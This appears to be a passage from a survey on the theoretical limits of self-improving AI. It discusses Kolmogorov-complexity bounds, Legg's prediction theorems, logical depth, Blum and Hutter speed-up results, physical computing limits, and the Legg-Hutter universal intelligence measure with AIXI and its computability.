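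In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash gave a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like. It was exponentially faster than any ordinary method then known, but it assumed that the data were already stored in a form that let the computer quickly prepare the quantum states it needed. In 2018 Ewin Tang noticed that the same form of storage lets an ordinary computer sample entries at random, favoring larger ones. She proved that a fairly small sample of this kind is enough to make similar recommendations. Her method reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial, and she and others soon found similar non-quantum replacements for several more quantum learning algorithms.

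These replacements work mainly when a few underlying patterns explain most of the data, and they do not cover every quantum learning algorithm. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme constructed a classification task on which a quantum learner has an exponential advantage, provided that a problem closely related to factoring is hard for ordinary computers. They designed the task around that problem, so the result is only weak evidence of a quantum advantage on images or text.

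Another approach is to train a quantum circuit by adjusting its settings, as developers train a neural network. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that, for large random circuits, the effect of almost every small adjustment shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, which leaves almost no indication of which adjustments would improve the circuit. Researchers have found circuits that avoid this problem, but ordinary computers can simulate many of them efficiently.

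The case for a quantum advantage is much stronger when the data are quantum. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues studied a learner that receives copies of an unknown state of *n* qubits and must predict the results of measurements on it. If the learner has to measure each copy as it arrives, the number of copies it needs grows exponentially with *n* for some tasks. A learner that can store copies in a quantum memory and measure two together needs a number roughly proportional to *n* for the same tasks. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes, and the group demonstrated an advantage in experiments with up to 40 qubits, despite noisy hardware.

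This could let a self-improving system learn much more from the same number of experiments when it studies new materials or designs quantum devices. It would not help with ordinary text or program code, which contain no quantum states to store.

### A proof about quantum complexity with a step from an AI system

AI systems have already contributed to the theory of quantum computing. In September 2025 Freek Witteveen and Scott Aaronson published a theorem about QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the proof is a quantum state and the verifier has a quantum computer. The verifier may sometimes reject a correct proof, and nobody knows whether the test can always be redesigned so that this never happens. Earlier that year, Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had shown how to make such mistakes extremely rare. The new theorem shows that no method can do substantially better if it treats the original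 test as a black box.

Aaronson described on his blog how GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, supplied a key step in the proof. The authors needed to show that the largest of a set of numbers associated with the test could not stay too close to 1 without reaching it. The model's first suggestions were wrong. After about half an hour of corrections, it proposed studying a single quantity that combines all the numbers and becomes very large when any of them approaches 1. The authors checked that this worked and used it.

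## What a closed program can still gain: Mahoney's bound on information, and the room for speed

A program can't leave its computability layer by rewriting its code or moving to quantum hardware, but it may still gain knowledge, skill and speed within that layer. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, proposed a model of how much information a program can gain without outside help. The amount is tiny, but it doesn't follow that self-improvement can achieve very little, although some writers have drawn that conclusion.

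### Programs that print their successors

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked the members of a mailing list for a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, which make random changes and keep those that pass a test the programmer chose. He also ruled out agents that receive advice on how to improve. Three months later he announced a draft paper with a definition of recursive self-improvement and a "rather trivial" program that met it.

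Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sets out the definitions. A *goal* is a function G that gives every possible output a score. P(t) is the output of program P when it has t steps to work in, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then. P has the goal G if, past some point, more time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it. Program Q improves on P if both have the goal, Q scores higher for some time limit, and Q does not fall behind at longer ones. (The survey misprints the last condition, but this is its evident sense.)

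An *improving sequence* is an endless list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, …, each improving on the one before. P₁ is recursively self-improving if every program in such a list prints the next one when given the special input −1.

A program that qualifies is easy to write. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and Pₙ prints n × t. On input −1, it prints its own text with n + 1 in place of n. Except at very short time limits, each program beats its predecessor. The sequence never ends, but nobody would call it an intelligence explosion.

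Denis (2008), another member of the list, objected in *A model of RSI* that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not separate a self-rewriting program from an ordinary one that gives better answers when it has more time. He had wanted to describe *closed* self-improvement, which uses no information beyond what is available at the start. By that standard he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, but he was willing to count books on how to write books.

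### The bound

A short recipe describes any program in a closed sequence: start with P₁, ask for the successor n − 1 times, and print the result. The recipe contains P₁, the number n and a few fixed instructions. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object,

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. The first logarithm is the length of n in binary, and the second roughly covers the cost of marking where n ends.

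For a million generations, n takes 20 bits and the marking about 10 more. The millionth program could fill a warehouse of disks, but P₁, the fixed instructions and about 30 bits would be enough to reconstruct it exactly. A billion generations would need only about 10 bits more than a million. The extra bits only specify where to stop, so they contain no information about the world.

This holds even when a program selects among a huge number of candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints the one with the highest score. The program's rules already determine the winner, so its complexity is hardly greater than the program's, however intricate it may look.

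The bound assumes that the program has no source of true randomness. A program that tosses coins and stores the results adds about one bit per toss, so 30 tosses would add as much information as a million generations. Random bits raise Kolmogorov complexity as fast as anything can, which suggests that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure ability.

### Legg's theorems on prediction

A program's complexity does limit its ability to predict. Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, asked whether a simpler program could make up for its lack of knowledge with brute-force computation, and cited a 2006 technical report by Shane Legg, *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg studied programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit at each step. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes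 on it. Here, a predictor of level n is one that learns every sequence that some program of at most n bits can generate.

Legg's first theorem is that a predictor of level n must have a complexity of at least about n bits. Given any predictor p, a program can generate a sequence by running p and writing down the opposite of each digit it predicts, so that p is wrong every time. If p always predicts 0, for example, the sequence is 111... This program contains only p and a few extra lines, so p fails on a sequence that is barely more complex than p is.

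The second theorem is that predictors of every level exist, but beyond a certain level, a formal system that proves only true statements can't prove that any particular program is one. Suppose it could for some level n. A short program could then search the system's proofs for one about a predictor of level n, and print that predictor. Apart from a fixed part that includes the system's rules, the search program contains only the number n, which takes about log n bits. But any predictor of level n has a complexity of at least about n, so for large n a program this short can't print one.

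Together, these theorems and Mahoney's bound imply that if a closed program starts with a complexity of 8 million bits (one megabyte), its millionth descendant can be a predictor of level at most about 8,000,030, apart from fixed constants. If the program replaces itself only when its formal system proves the successor's level, it will stop improving at some fixed level unless it adopts new axioms.

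A one-megabyte program written by people is probably nowhere near its ceiling of level 8 million, so its descendants could improve enormously without adding a single bit. Yudkowsky similarly argues about the halting problem that a limit on what a program of a given size could solve is no reason to expect an actual program to come close to it. Level n also requires success on *every* sequence of complexity up to n, so a program can still learn some sequences more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 learns a sequence of a billion random digits followed by endless zeros, which is far more complex than the predictor.

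### Whether few bits mean little gain

From Mahoney's bound, Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving programs could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge in practice. A stronger argument circulated on Twitter: a more intelligent program must be more complex, no program can print one more complex than itself, and so recursive self-improvement is impossible. (The second premise is true up to a constant and the logarithm.)

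*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* explains why the first premise is false. A bad predictor can be very complex, because describing it means describing exactly how it goes wrong. One reader of the essay compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other, which is simpler and more accurate, stores the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola.

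AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how much a closed program can gain. Its chess version began with the rules, a learning method and a neural network with random weights. To choose a move, it used the network's estimates to decide which continuations to explore. This search usually produced a better choice than the network's first estimate, so training adjusted the network towards that choice, and the next search began from better estimates. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training, and played 44 million games against itself in all.

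If the random numbers come from a fixed formula, as they can on an ordinary computer, the original program and the number of games determine the trained network. That number, 44 million, takes 26 bits to write in binary. A comment on the *Contra Anton* essay makes the same point about Go: AlphaZero has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity after one game of self-play as after 10^20, but the extra training matters to anyone who wants to play now.

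Mahoney also listed the objection that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns this into a proof. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, then it could solve the problem all along, because the rewriting could have been part of its solution. This is correct if time is unlimited, and is a simple case of Lu's simulation theorem. But because the argument ignores how long the rewriting takes, it would also mean that the untrained AlphaZero was already a champion, since it could have played 44 million practice games before its first move.

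### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, one of the physicists behind the lower bound on quantum search, introduced a quantity in 1988 that separates the trained network from the untrained one. The *logical depth* of an object is the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest program, or from one that is only a few bits longer. (Bennett allowed the few bits because a slightly longer program is sometimes much faster.)

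A row of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, though very complex, because its shortest program contains the tosses and copies them out. AlphaZero's trained weights are probably deep. AlphaZero examined about 800 positions for every move in training, so its 44 million games of around a hundred moves each required some 3.5 trillion network evaluations. No known short program produces the same weights much faster, but nobody has proved that none exists.

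Bennett proved that no fast program can turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a small probability if it makes random choices. This "slow growth law" means that a closed system can't acquire depth without running for a long time. But depth measures only the work that went into an object, and a long calculation can produce something useless.

### Information from outside

A closed program can work out the consequences of the information it starts with, but neither it nor a more intelligent successor can find out facts that this information leaves open, such as the result of a hidden coin toss.

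Yudkowsky argues that observation helps much less with mathematics. A program with unlimited memory could simulate every possible observation and its own reaction to each, so a proof written in the sky would give it nothing it couldn't have found without looking. Looking at the stars would mainly show it where in the universe it is. The argument depends heavily on unlimited memory, because on real hardware a proof from outside can replace a search that would never have finished.

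Mahoney estimated that the human genome contributes about 10^7 bits and that a brain can learn about 10^9. If those estimates are roughly right, a person can learn a hundred times as much information as they inherit, which suggests that much of human ability comes from outside.

AI developers also rely on data from outside, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite an estimate that high-quality training text will run out later this decade. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. But a model can also spend extra computing time on an answer, keep the better results and train on those, much as AlphaZero does with its searches. Genewein and colleagues think methods like this, together with simulations, could keep the shortage of data from stopping progress. In the terms used here, these methods would increase depth but add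 almost no information unless somebody checked the results against the world.

### Programs that can always be faster

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will improve explosively, argued in 2016 that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher, and that an old processor too slow for live speech recognition can do it if someone speeds it up. These replies show that speed makes some abilities usable, but not that it would enable a dog to play chess. A self-improving program can also find faster methods, and for some problems there is always a faster one.

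In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any computable speed-up, such as from 2^t steps to t, he showed how to construct a function f for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. If one program for f takes 2^65536 steps on an input large enough for three successive speed-ups to apply, another may take 65,536, another 16 and another 4.

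Blum's theorem does not give a self-improving program a way to use these speed-ups. Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no general method turns a program for such a function into the faster one. The faster program may still be slower on a finite set of inputs, which could include every input anyone will ever try. The functions are also artificial, since Blum built them to allow such speed-ups.

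Many ordinary problems leave little room for improvement. Any method that sorts a million names by comparing two at a time needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because fewer could not distinguish all the possible orderings. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most 19 million. Yampolskiy gives the example of applying a program that speeds up other programs to its own code. The first round might gain 20 percent and the second 3 percent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

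Diminishing returns can add up to an infinite total. Yampolskiy points out that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. However, the sum takes about 272 million terms to pass 20. If each generation's gain shrank in this way, the system would improve forever, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that, in one precise sense, already includes every speed-up that a program could prove. It starts with any correct program for a problem, however slow, and divides its time among three tasks:

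- It searches through all proofs for programs that provably solve the same problem within a provable time limit.
- It calculates those time limits for the current input to find which program should finish first.
- It runs the best program found so far.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time limit t(x) on input x. Hutter proved that his algorithm takes at most

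5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. If the time limit is quick to calculate, then on large enough inputs the algorithm takes little more than five times as long as the best provable program. It never rewrites itself. A system that spent a thousand generations proving that its successors were faster could eventually beat it by only about a factor of five.

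The constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice. It includes the time spent searching for the proof, and it doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, c is more than 10^300. Almost everything that programmers mean by a faster program is a matter of constants, and a self-improving system would have plenty of room to improve them.

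Hutter's result is consistent with Blum's. Hutter's algorithm is a program for Blum's function f, so by Blum's result another program computes f far more than five times faster. That program must fail at least one of Hutter's conditions. It may have no proof of correctness, or no provable time limit that is both tight and quick to calculate.

### Physical limits

Faster hardware runs into limits that no design can avoid. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature and is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, around 240 million times as much. The real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle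 do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results.

Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981 that the information a region can hold can't exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times the energy inside. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Seth Lloyd's estimate of 10^31 bits, which Wiedermann used, is lower because Lloyd calculated what the matter could store if all of it turned into radiation at about a billion degrees.

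Lloyd also calculated a maximum speed for computation in 2000. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter went into computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15. Genewein and colleagues give a growth factor of 1.5 per year for computing power per dollar. If computing power per kilogram grew that fast, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 200 years.

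Yampolskiy argues that these limits may be too far away to affect how an intelligence explosion would look to us. He is right for many purposes, but the limits are surprisingly close for problems that grow exponentially. At one operation per row, an H100 could work through a truth table for 74 statements in a year. In the same time, a kilogram of matter running at Lloyd's limit could work through a table for only 193.

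### "Only speed and memory"

Genewein and colleagues ask whether present AI systems can form genuinely new concepts, or whether their superhuman results come solely from superhuman speed and memory. They discuss a hypothesis by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to the physical world. To illustrate, they imagine a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity.

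This example mixes two kinds of ignorance. Scientists before Newton had not measured the slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Einstein's theory later explained, and thought alone could not have supplied the measurement. Calculus, which they also lacked, is mathematics, so a closed program could eventually derive it. Whether a neural network would do so in a reasonable time is an open question. AlphaZero learned strong chess strategy without seeing any human games, which is some evidence that a program can go beyond the ideas people give it, but the rules of chess contain all the information it needed.

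A closed program would therefore gain only speed and memory if "speed" covers everything the first version could have done with unlimited time, which stretches the word a long way. Sorting 20 names by trying every order could mean checking up to 2.4 × 10^18 orders, while merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons. A program that discovered merge sort would have a better method on the same processor. In the same way, a closed program might become a far better mathematician and programmer. To learn more physics or biology than its data already implied, it would need new observations, and many experiments take just as long however fast the experimenter thinks.

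## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: a scale whose top cannot be computed

A self-improving system may find better methods, move to faster hardware and make new observations at the same time. To tell whether one version is more intelligent than the last, an observer needs a measure that accounts for all of these. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that makes no reference to people. They had surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this phrase into a formula that assigns every possible agent a single number, its *universal intelligence*.

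### The formula

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Legg and Veness (2011) suggest in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that practically any problem fits this scheme, including writing an award-winning novel.

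The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in environment μ, averaged over any chance events. The definition allows only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The sum includes every such environment that a program can simulate.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment μ by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to favour agents that try simple explanations first, as Ockham's razor recommends. The weights also keep the sum finite, because they add up to no more than 1 if the programming language marks where each program ends.

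The score depends only on behaviour, so two agents that always choose the same actions are equally intelligent by this measure, even if one takes a nanosecond to choose each action and the other takes a century.

### A toy version with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits.

| Complexity | Weight |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
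| 10 | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.00098 |

An agent that earned the full reward in the first two environments and nothing in the third would score 0.28125. Mastering the third as well would add less than 0.001. If the agent lost 0.4 percent of its reward in the simplest environment while it learned the hardest, its score would fall. An agent that mastered only the hardest environment would score less than 0.001, although people might find it the most impressive.

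The full measure has enormously many environments at every level of complexity, almost enough to make up for their shrinking weights. A general ability, such as learning any repeating pattern, would help in a great many of them at once and could raise the score far more than mastering a single environment. But since all the weights together add up to at most 1, the total weight of the environments above level *n* still falls towards zero as *n* grows. (It does so more slowly than any function that a program could calculate.)

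The scale therefore has a top, and a self-improving system's gains must eventually become small. If its score never falls, at most a thousand generations can gain 0.001 or more, and at most a million can gain 0.000001 or more. The system could go on improving forever, but an observer who measured scores to three decimal places would eventually stop seeing any change. Gains that shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are impossible on this scale because their total is infinite.

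### AIXI

The agent at the top is Hutter's AIXI. A small version of it can work with the toy environments. Suppose that each turn offers a left and a right lever, only one of which pays:

- In the environment of complexity 2, it is always the left lever.
- In the environment of complexity 5, it is always the right lever.
- In the environment of complexity 10, it is right, right, left, over and over.

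The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The first has the greatest weight, so the agent pulls the left lever. If it gets a reward, it keeps pulling left. If it doesn't, the agent rules out the first environment and pulls right on the second turn, since both remaining environments would reward that. On the third turn, the two environments reward different levers. The simpler one has 32 times the weight of the other, so the agent pulls right again. If it gets nothing, only the third environment is left, and the agent makes no more mistakes.

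AIXI does the same with all computable environments. It discards those that contradict its observations, reweights the rest by how well they predicted those observations, and calculates the expected reward of every possible plan. Then it takes the first action of the best plan and starts again. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces these ideas to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis consistent with the facts, and to Ockham, Bayes and Richard Bellman's decision theory.

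Υ(π) is the reward that agent π can expect if its environment is drawn at random according to the weights. Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that maximises this quantity, so no agent can score higher. AIXI is therefore only as good a model of intelligence as the weights are.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

No program can run AIXI, because no program can compute the weights. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how uncomputable it is. They argued that an ideal agent should at least be *limit computable*, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. An agent is limit computable if some program can keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on the right one. AIXI as Hutter first defined it is not limit computable.

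One difficulty is that two actions may be equally good. Suppose an environment shows the agent a program and offers two levers. The left one gives a reward of exactly one half. The right one gives slightly more if the program stops and prints 1, slightly less if it stops and prints 0, and exactly one half if it never stops. No computable agent can choose a best lever for every program, since it could wait forever for a difference to appear. But an agent that can accept losing up to 0.001 can calculate both rewards to four decimal places and take whichever looks larger.

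The other difficulty comes from the original definition of future reward, which counts a reward only if the environment goes on producing observations forever. Whether it will do so is a question about every future step. Leike and Hutter switched to a definition that counts each reward as it arrives, and this lowered AIXI's place in the arithmetical hierarchy. They obtained the following upper bounds for agents with an unlimited future:

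| | Best action | Action within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Agent that knows its (computable) environment | Δ₂ | computable |

Limit computable means in Δ₂, the class computable with a halting oracle, so the revised, approximate AIXI qualifies. Each increase of one in the subscript requires another layer of oracles. Leike and Hutter also proved that, for a suitable universal machine, neither version under the original definition is limit computable, and the revised, approximate version is not computable.

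A program can therefore imitate the approximate AIXI in the limit, which is little help to an agent that has to act today.

### What computable agents can score

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a second paper from 2015, Leike and Hutter asked which scores are possible. One computable environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and another gives none whatever it does, so every score is strictly between 0 and 1. No computable agent gets the highest possible score, but computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the score of any agent, computable or not.

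The proof uses a lookup table. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so rewards far enough in the future hardly matter. If each turn counts for one percent less than the turn before, everything after turn 1,000 makes up about 0.004 percent of the total. A program can store what AIXI would do in the first 1,000 turns, act arbitrarily after that, and still score within 0.00005 of AIXI.

A universal intelligence score therefore can't show that an agent is a hypercomputer, because for any hypercomputer there is an ordinary program whose score matches it to as many decimal places as we choose. If a self-improving system did find a way past the Turing limit, its universal intelligence might rise no more than it would after an ordinary upgrade. The last row of the table above helps to explain why. An agent that knows which computable environment it is in can already get as close as it likes to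 the best result by ordinary computation, so an oracle helps only while the agent is still working out which environment it is in.

Nobody could build the lookup table. Even with only two possible responses per turn, it would need about 2^1000 entries, and nobody could compute them without already having AIXI. So real programs may score far below the top, and a hypercomputer could outscore them by a large margin. But a large margin would not identify the hypercomputer either, because a better ordinary program could also achieve one.

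These results don't rule out a program that produces better agents without end. It could go through all finite lookup tables, try each in more and more simulated environments, and keep a running total of the weighted reward each table is sure to earn. These totals can only rise, since rewards are never negative and finding a shorter program for an environment only increases its weight. If the program always outputs the table with the highest total so far, the scores of its outputs will approach the maximum, but the totals don't show how far the scores are from it.

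### The choice of universal machine

K depends on the choice of programming language, or universal machine. This matters little for prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. It can matter much more for an agent, because a single early mistake may deprive it of all later reward.

In the toy version, another language might give the three environments complexities of 5, 10 and 2. The agent that mastered only the third would then score 0.25 and the agent that mastered the other two about 0.03, reversing their ranking under the first language.

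Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, as long as that policy brings some reward. Suppose an environment behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after it does anything else. One can design a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program and so a very large weight. An AIXI built on that machine does nothing because it expects to lose all future reward if it acts, so it never finds out that this expectation is wrong.

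Some versions of AIXI score almost as low as possible when a universal machine other than their own sets the weights. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives a score almost as high as possible. Under some machines, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because the first action determines nearly the whole score.

Requiring a short translator between any acceptable machine and a standard one would not exclude these contrived machines, because the translators Leike and Hutter needed are short. With a margin of one in a thousand, the biased machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The requirement would also not settle which machine is the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the averaging procedure he tried has no stable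 result.

Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems is a bigger problem for the idea of self-improvement. It shows that when all computable environments count, no new version of a system can do at least as well as the old one in every environment and better in some. For any agent, and any rival that behaves differently, there is an environment that rewards the agent's behaviour and punishes the rival's. A self-improving system that gains in one environment must therefore lose in another, and whether it has improved overall depends on the weight given to each environment. This is the deepest of the three failures described in the background section, since people who choose different weights may rank the same two versions differently.

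The disagreement is probably mild in practice, because environments that punish agents for thinking are rare in ordinary life and most people would give them little weight. But that judgment relies on knowledge of the actual world, which the formula was not supposed to need.

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis, sometimes explores even when it expects this to reduce its reward, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine it uses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version that is limit computable. The performance guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by exploring its way into an inescapable trap and then behaving as well as possible there.

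### A test made of random programs

In 2011, Legg and Veness tried to turn the formula into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by writing programs one random symbol at a time until an end marker came up. A particular program of *n* bits appears with probability 2^(−*n*), so short programs turn up most often and no one has to calculate K. The agent spends a fixed number of turns in each environment, and its AIQ is its average reward.

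The programs were in BF, a language with eight instructions, and Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. Rewards ran from −100 to 100, and a random bit determined whether their sign was reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. Since no method can always tell whether a program will stop, Legg and Veness allowed each program 1,000 steps per turn and discarded those that took longer. About 90 percent finished in time. They expected more powerful hardware to allow a higher limit, which would make the estimates more accurate.

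They chose BF for convenience and knew the choice would affect the results. For example, a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists. They thought the best of the more complex options would be a machine resembling the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and simple physics, though it would be much harder to build.

The AIQ could not measure a self-improving system's progress very far. Random programs short enough to turn up in a sample practically never contain anything like the rules of chess, and the time limit removes environments that need long calculations. Small differences also take many programs to detect. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an agent's results typically vary by 0.3 from one program to the next, measuring its average to within about 0.001 takes some 90,000 programs, and to within a millionth takes 90 billion. Legg and Veness reduced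 the number needed to compare two agents by testing both on the same programs, but it still grows with the square of the precision.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. He argues that a speed explosion need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

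Hutter imagines a society of simulated people whose computers become faster and faster. If the people and their simulated surroundings speed up together, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Hutter adds that a society which stores its information as compactly as possible would look like random noise from outside. An intelligence explosion might then happen without anyone being able to observe it.

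If only the people speed up, they can think longer about each thing they see and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much thought a given amount of information can support. If only the surroundings speed up, the people have more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The formula has the same ambiguity, because a faster processor adds nothing to the score of an agent that would have chosen the same actions anyway but may add a lot if the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks.

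Hutter then considers the upper bound. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, intelligence could not explode, because the best strategy is easy to learn and nothing beats it. Chess also has a best strategy, but no computer could find it by searching every game to the end, so players can keep getting closer to it. If the perfect player has intelligence 1, and a program's intelligence rises steadily from 0 to 1 over some period, nothing seems to explode. But replacing the score I with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score goes to infinity at the end of the period. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, since a player who scores 0.001 higher on it is only slightly more intelligent.

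Chess players use both bounded and unbounded scales. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91 percent of the available points, one rated 800 above can expect 99 percent, and one rated 1,200 above 99.9 percent. The percentage and the rating difference describe the same results, but only the percentage has a maximum. Any unbounded scale can be converted to one between 0 and 1, so the fact that Υ has a maximum can't settle whether intelligence can explode. The useful question is what agents near the top could do that agents further down could not.

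Hutter sees this too, and suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race, though he admits that the analogy is weak. He also asks where humans are on the scale. If they are far from the top, they might experience something like an explosion even though the scale is bounded. If they are near it, the best machines would be more intelligent than humans but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but says he cannot rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he finds no good argument that the series should stop near humans.

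He is less convincing when he calls an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish without a change in hardware. Chess is only one game, and performance in it has an upper bound, but the result shows that learning alone can greatly improve a system.

### Bennett's objection to intelligent software

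Leike and Hutter's results led Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, to a broader objection. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the very idea of intelligent software is flawed. Let f₁ be the software, f₂ whatever interprets it, and f₃ the world in which it pursues its goals. How well it does is then

f₃(f₂(f₁)),

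which depends on f₂(f₁) and not on f₁ alone. A file that plays excellent chess on one machine may do nothing on another, so a claim about how intelligent the file is means little without the machine. Bennett calls the mistake *computational dualism*, after Descartes's theory that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body through the pineal gland.

This is true of software, but Legg and Hutter score behaviour, which already belongs to the running system f₂(f₁). Their scores are subjective because they depend on a separate reference machine, which sets the weights of the environments and stays the same when the agent moves to other hardware. Bennett uses f₂ for both the machine that runs the agent and the reference machine, and he admits that the notation is loose.

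Bennett proposes to describe a system by the finite set of facts that its body can register or bring about. The system learns by finding the rules that fit all the examples and adopting the *weakest*, which is the one that leaves the most possibilities open. If the correct switch has always been red and on the left, "press the red switch" is weaker than "press the red switch on the left" and applies in more situations. Bennett reports a proof that, if all tasks are equally likely, no other criterion for choosing between rules lets a system learn from fewer examples. This gives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour for any body, and he concludes that general AI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised".

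Bennett calls the bound objective, but it depends on treating all tasks as equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean the environment favours some goals over others. However, what counts as one task depends on which facts the description includes, so a different description would change the probabilities. The bound therefore depends on the choice of description, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of universal machine. The bound also applies to only one body at a time. If a self-improving system redesigns its sensors and processors, it changes the set of facts it can register, and the old bound no longer applies.

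### Quantum AIXI

In Perrier's Quantum AIXI, the agent and its environment are both quantum systems and may be entangled. The agent can act on the environment without measuring it, which preserves superpositions, or it can measure it. A measurement produces an ordinary observation and a reward but disturbs what it measures, so the order of the agent's measurements affects the results. The agent can't avoid this by copying the state first, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. In the weights, Perrier replaces K with the length of the shortest program that makes a universal quantum computer reproduce the environment to within a fixed error.

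Quantum AIXI is still by definition the agent with the highest expected reward, now under the quantum weights. The quantum version of K is uncomputable, like the original. If all the quantities the agent can measure in the environment are compatible, meaning that measuring one doesn't disturb another, Quantum AIXI reduces to ordinary AIXI.

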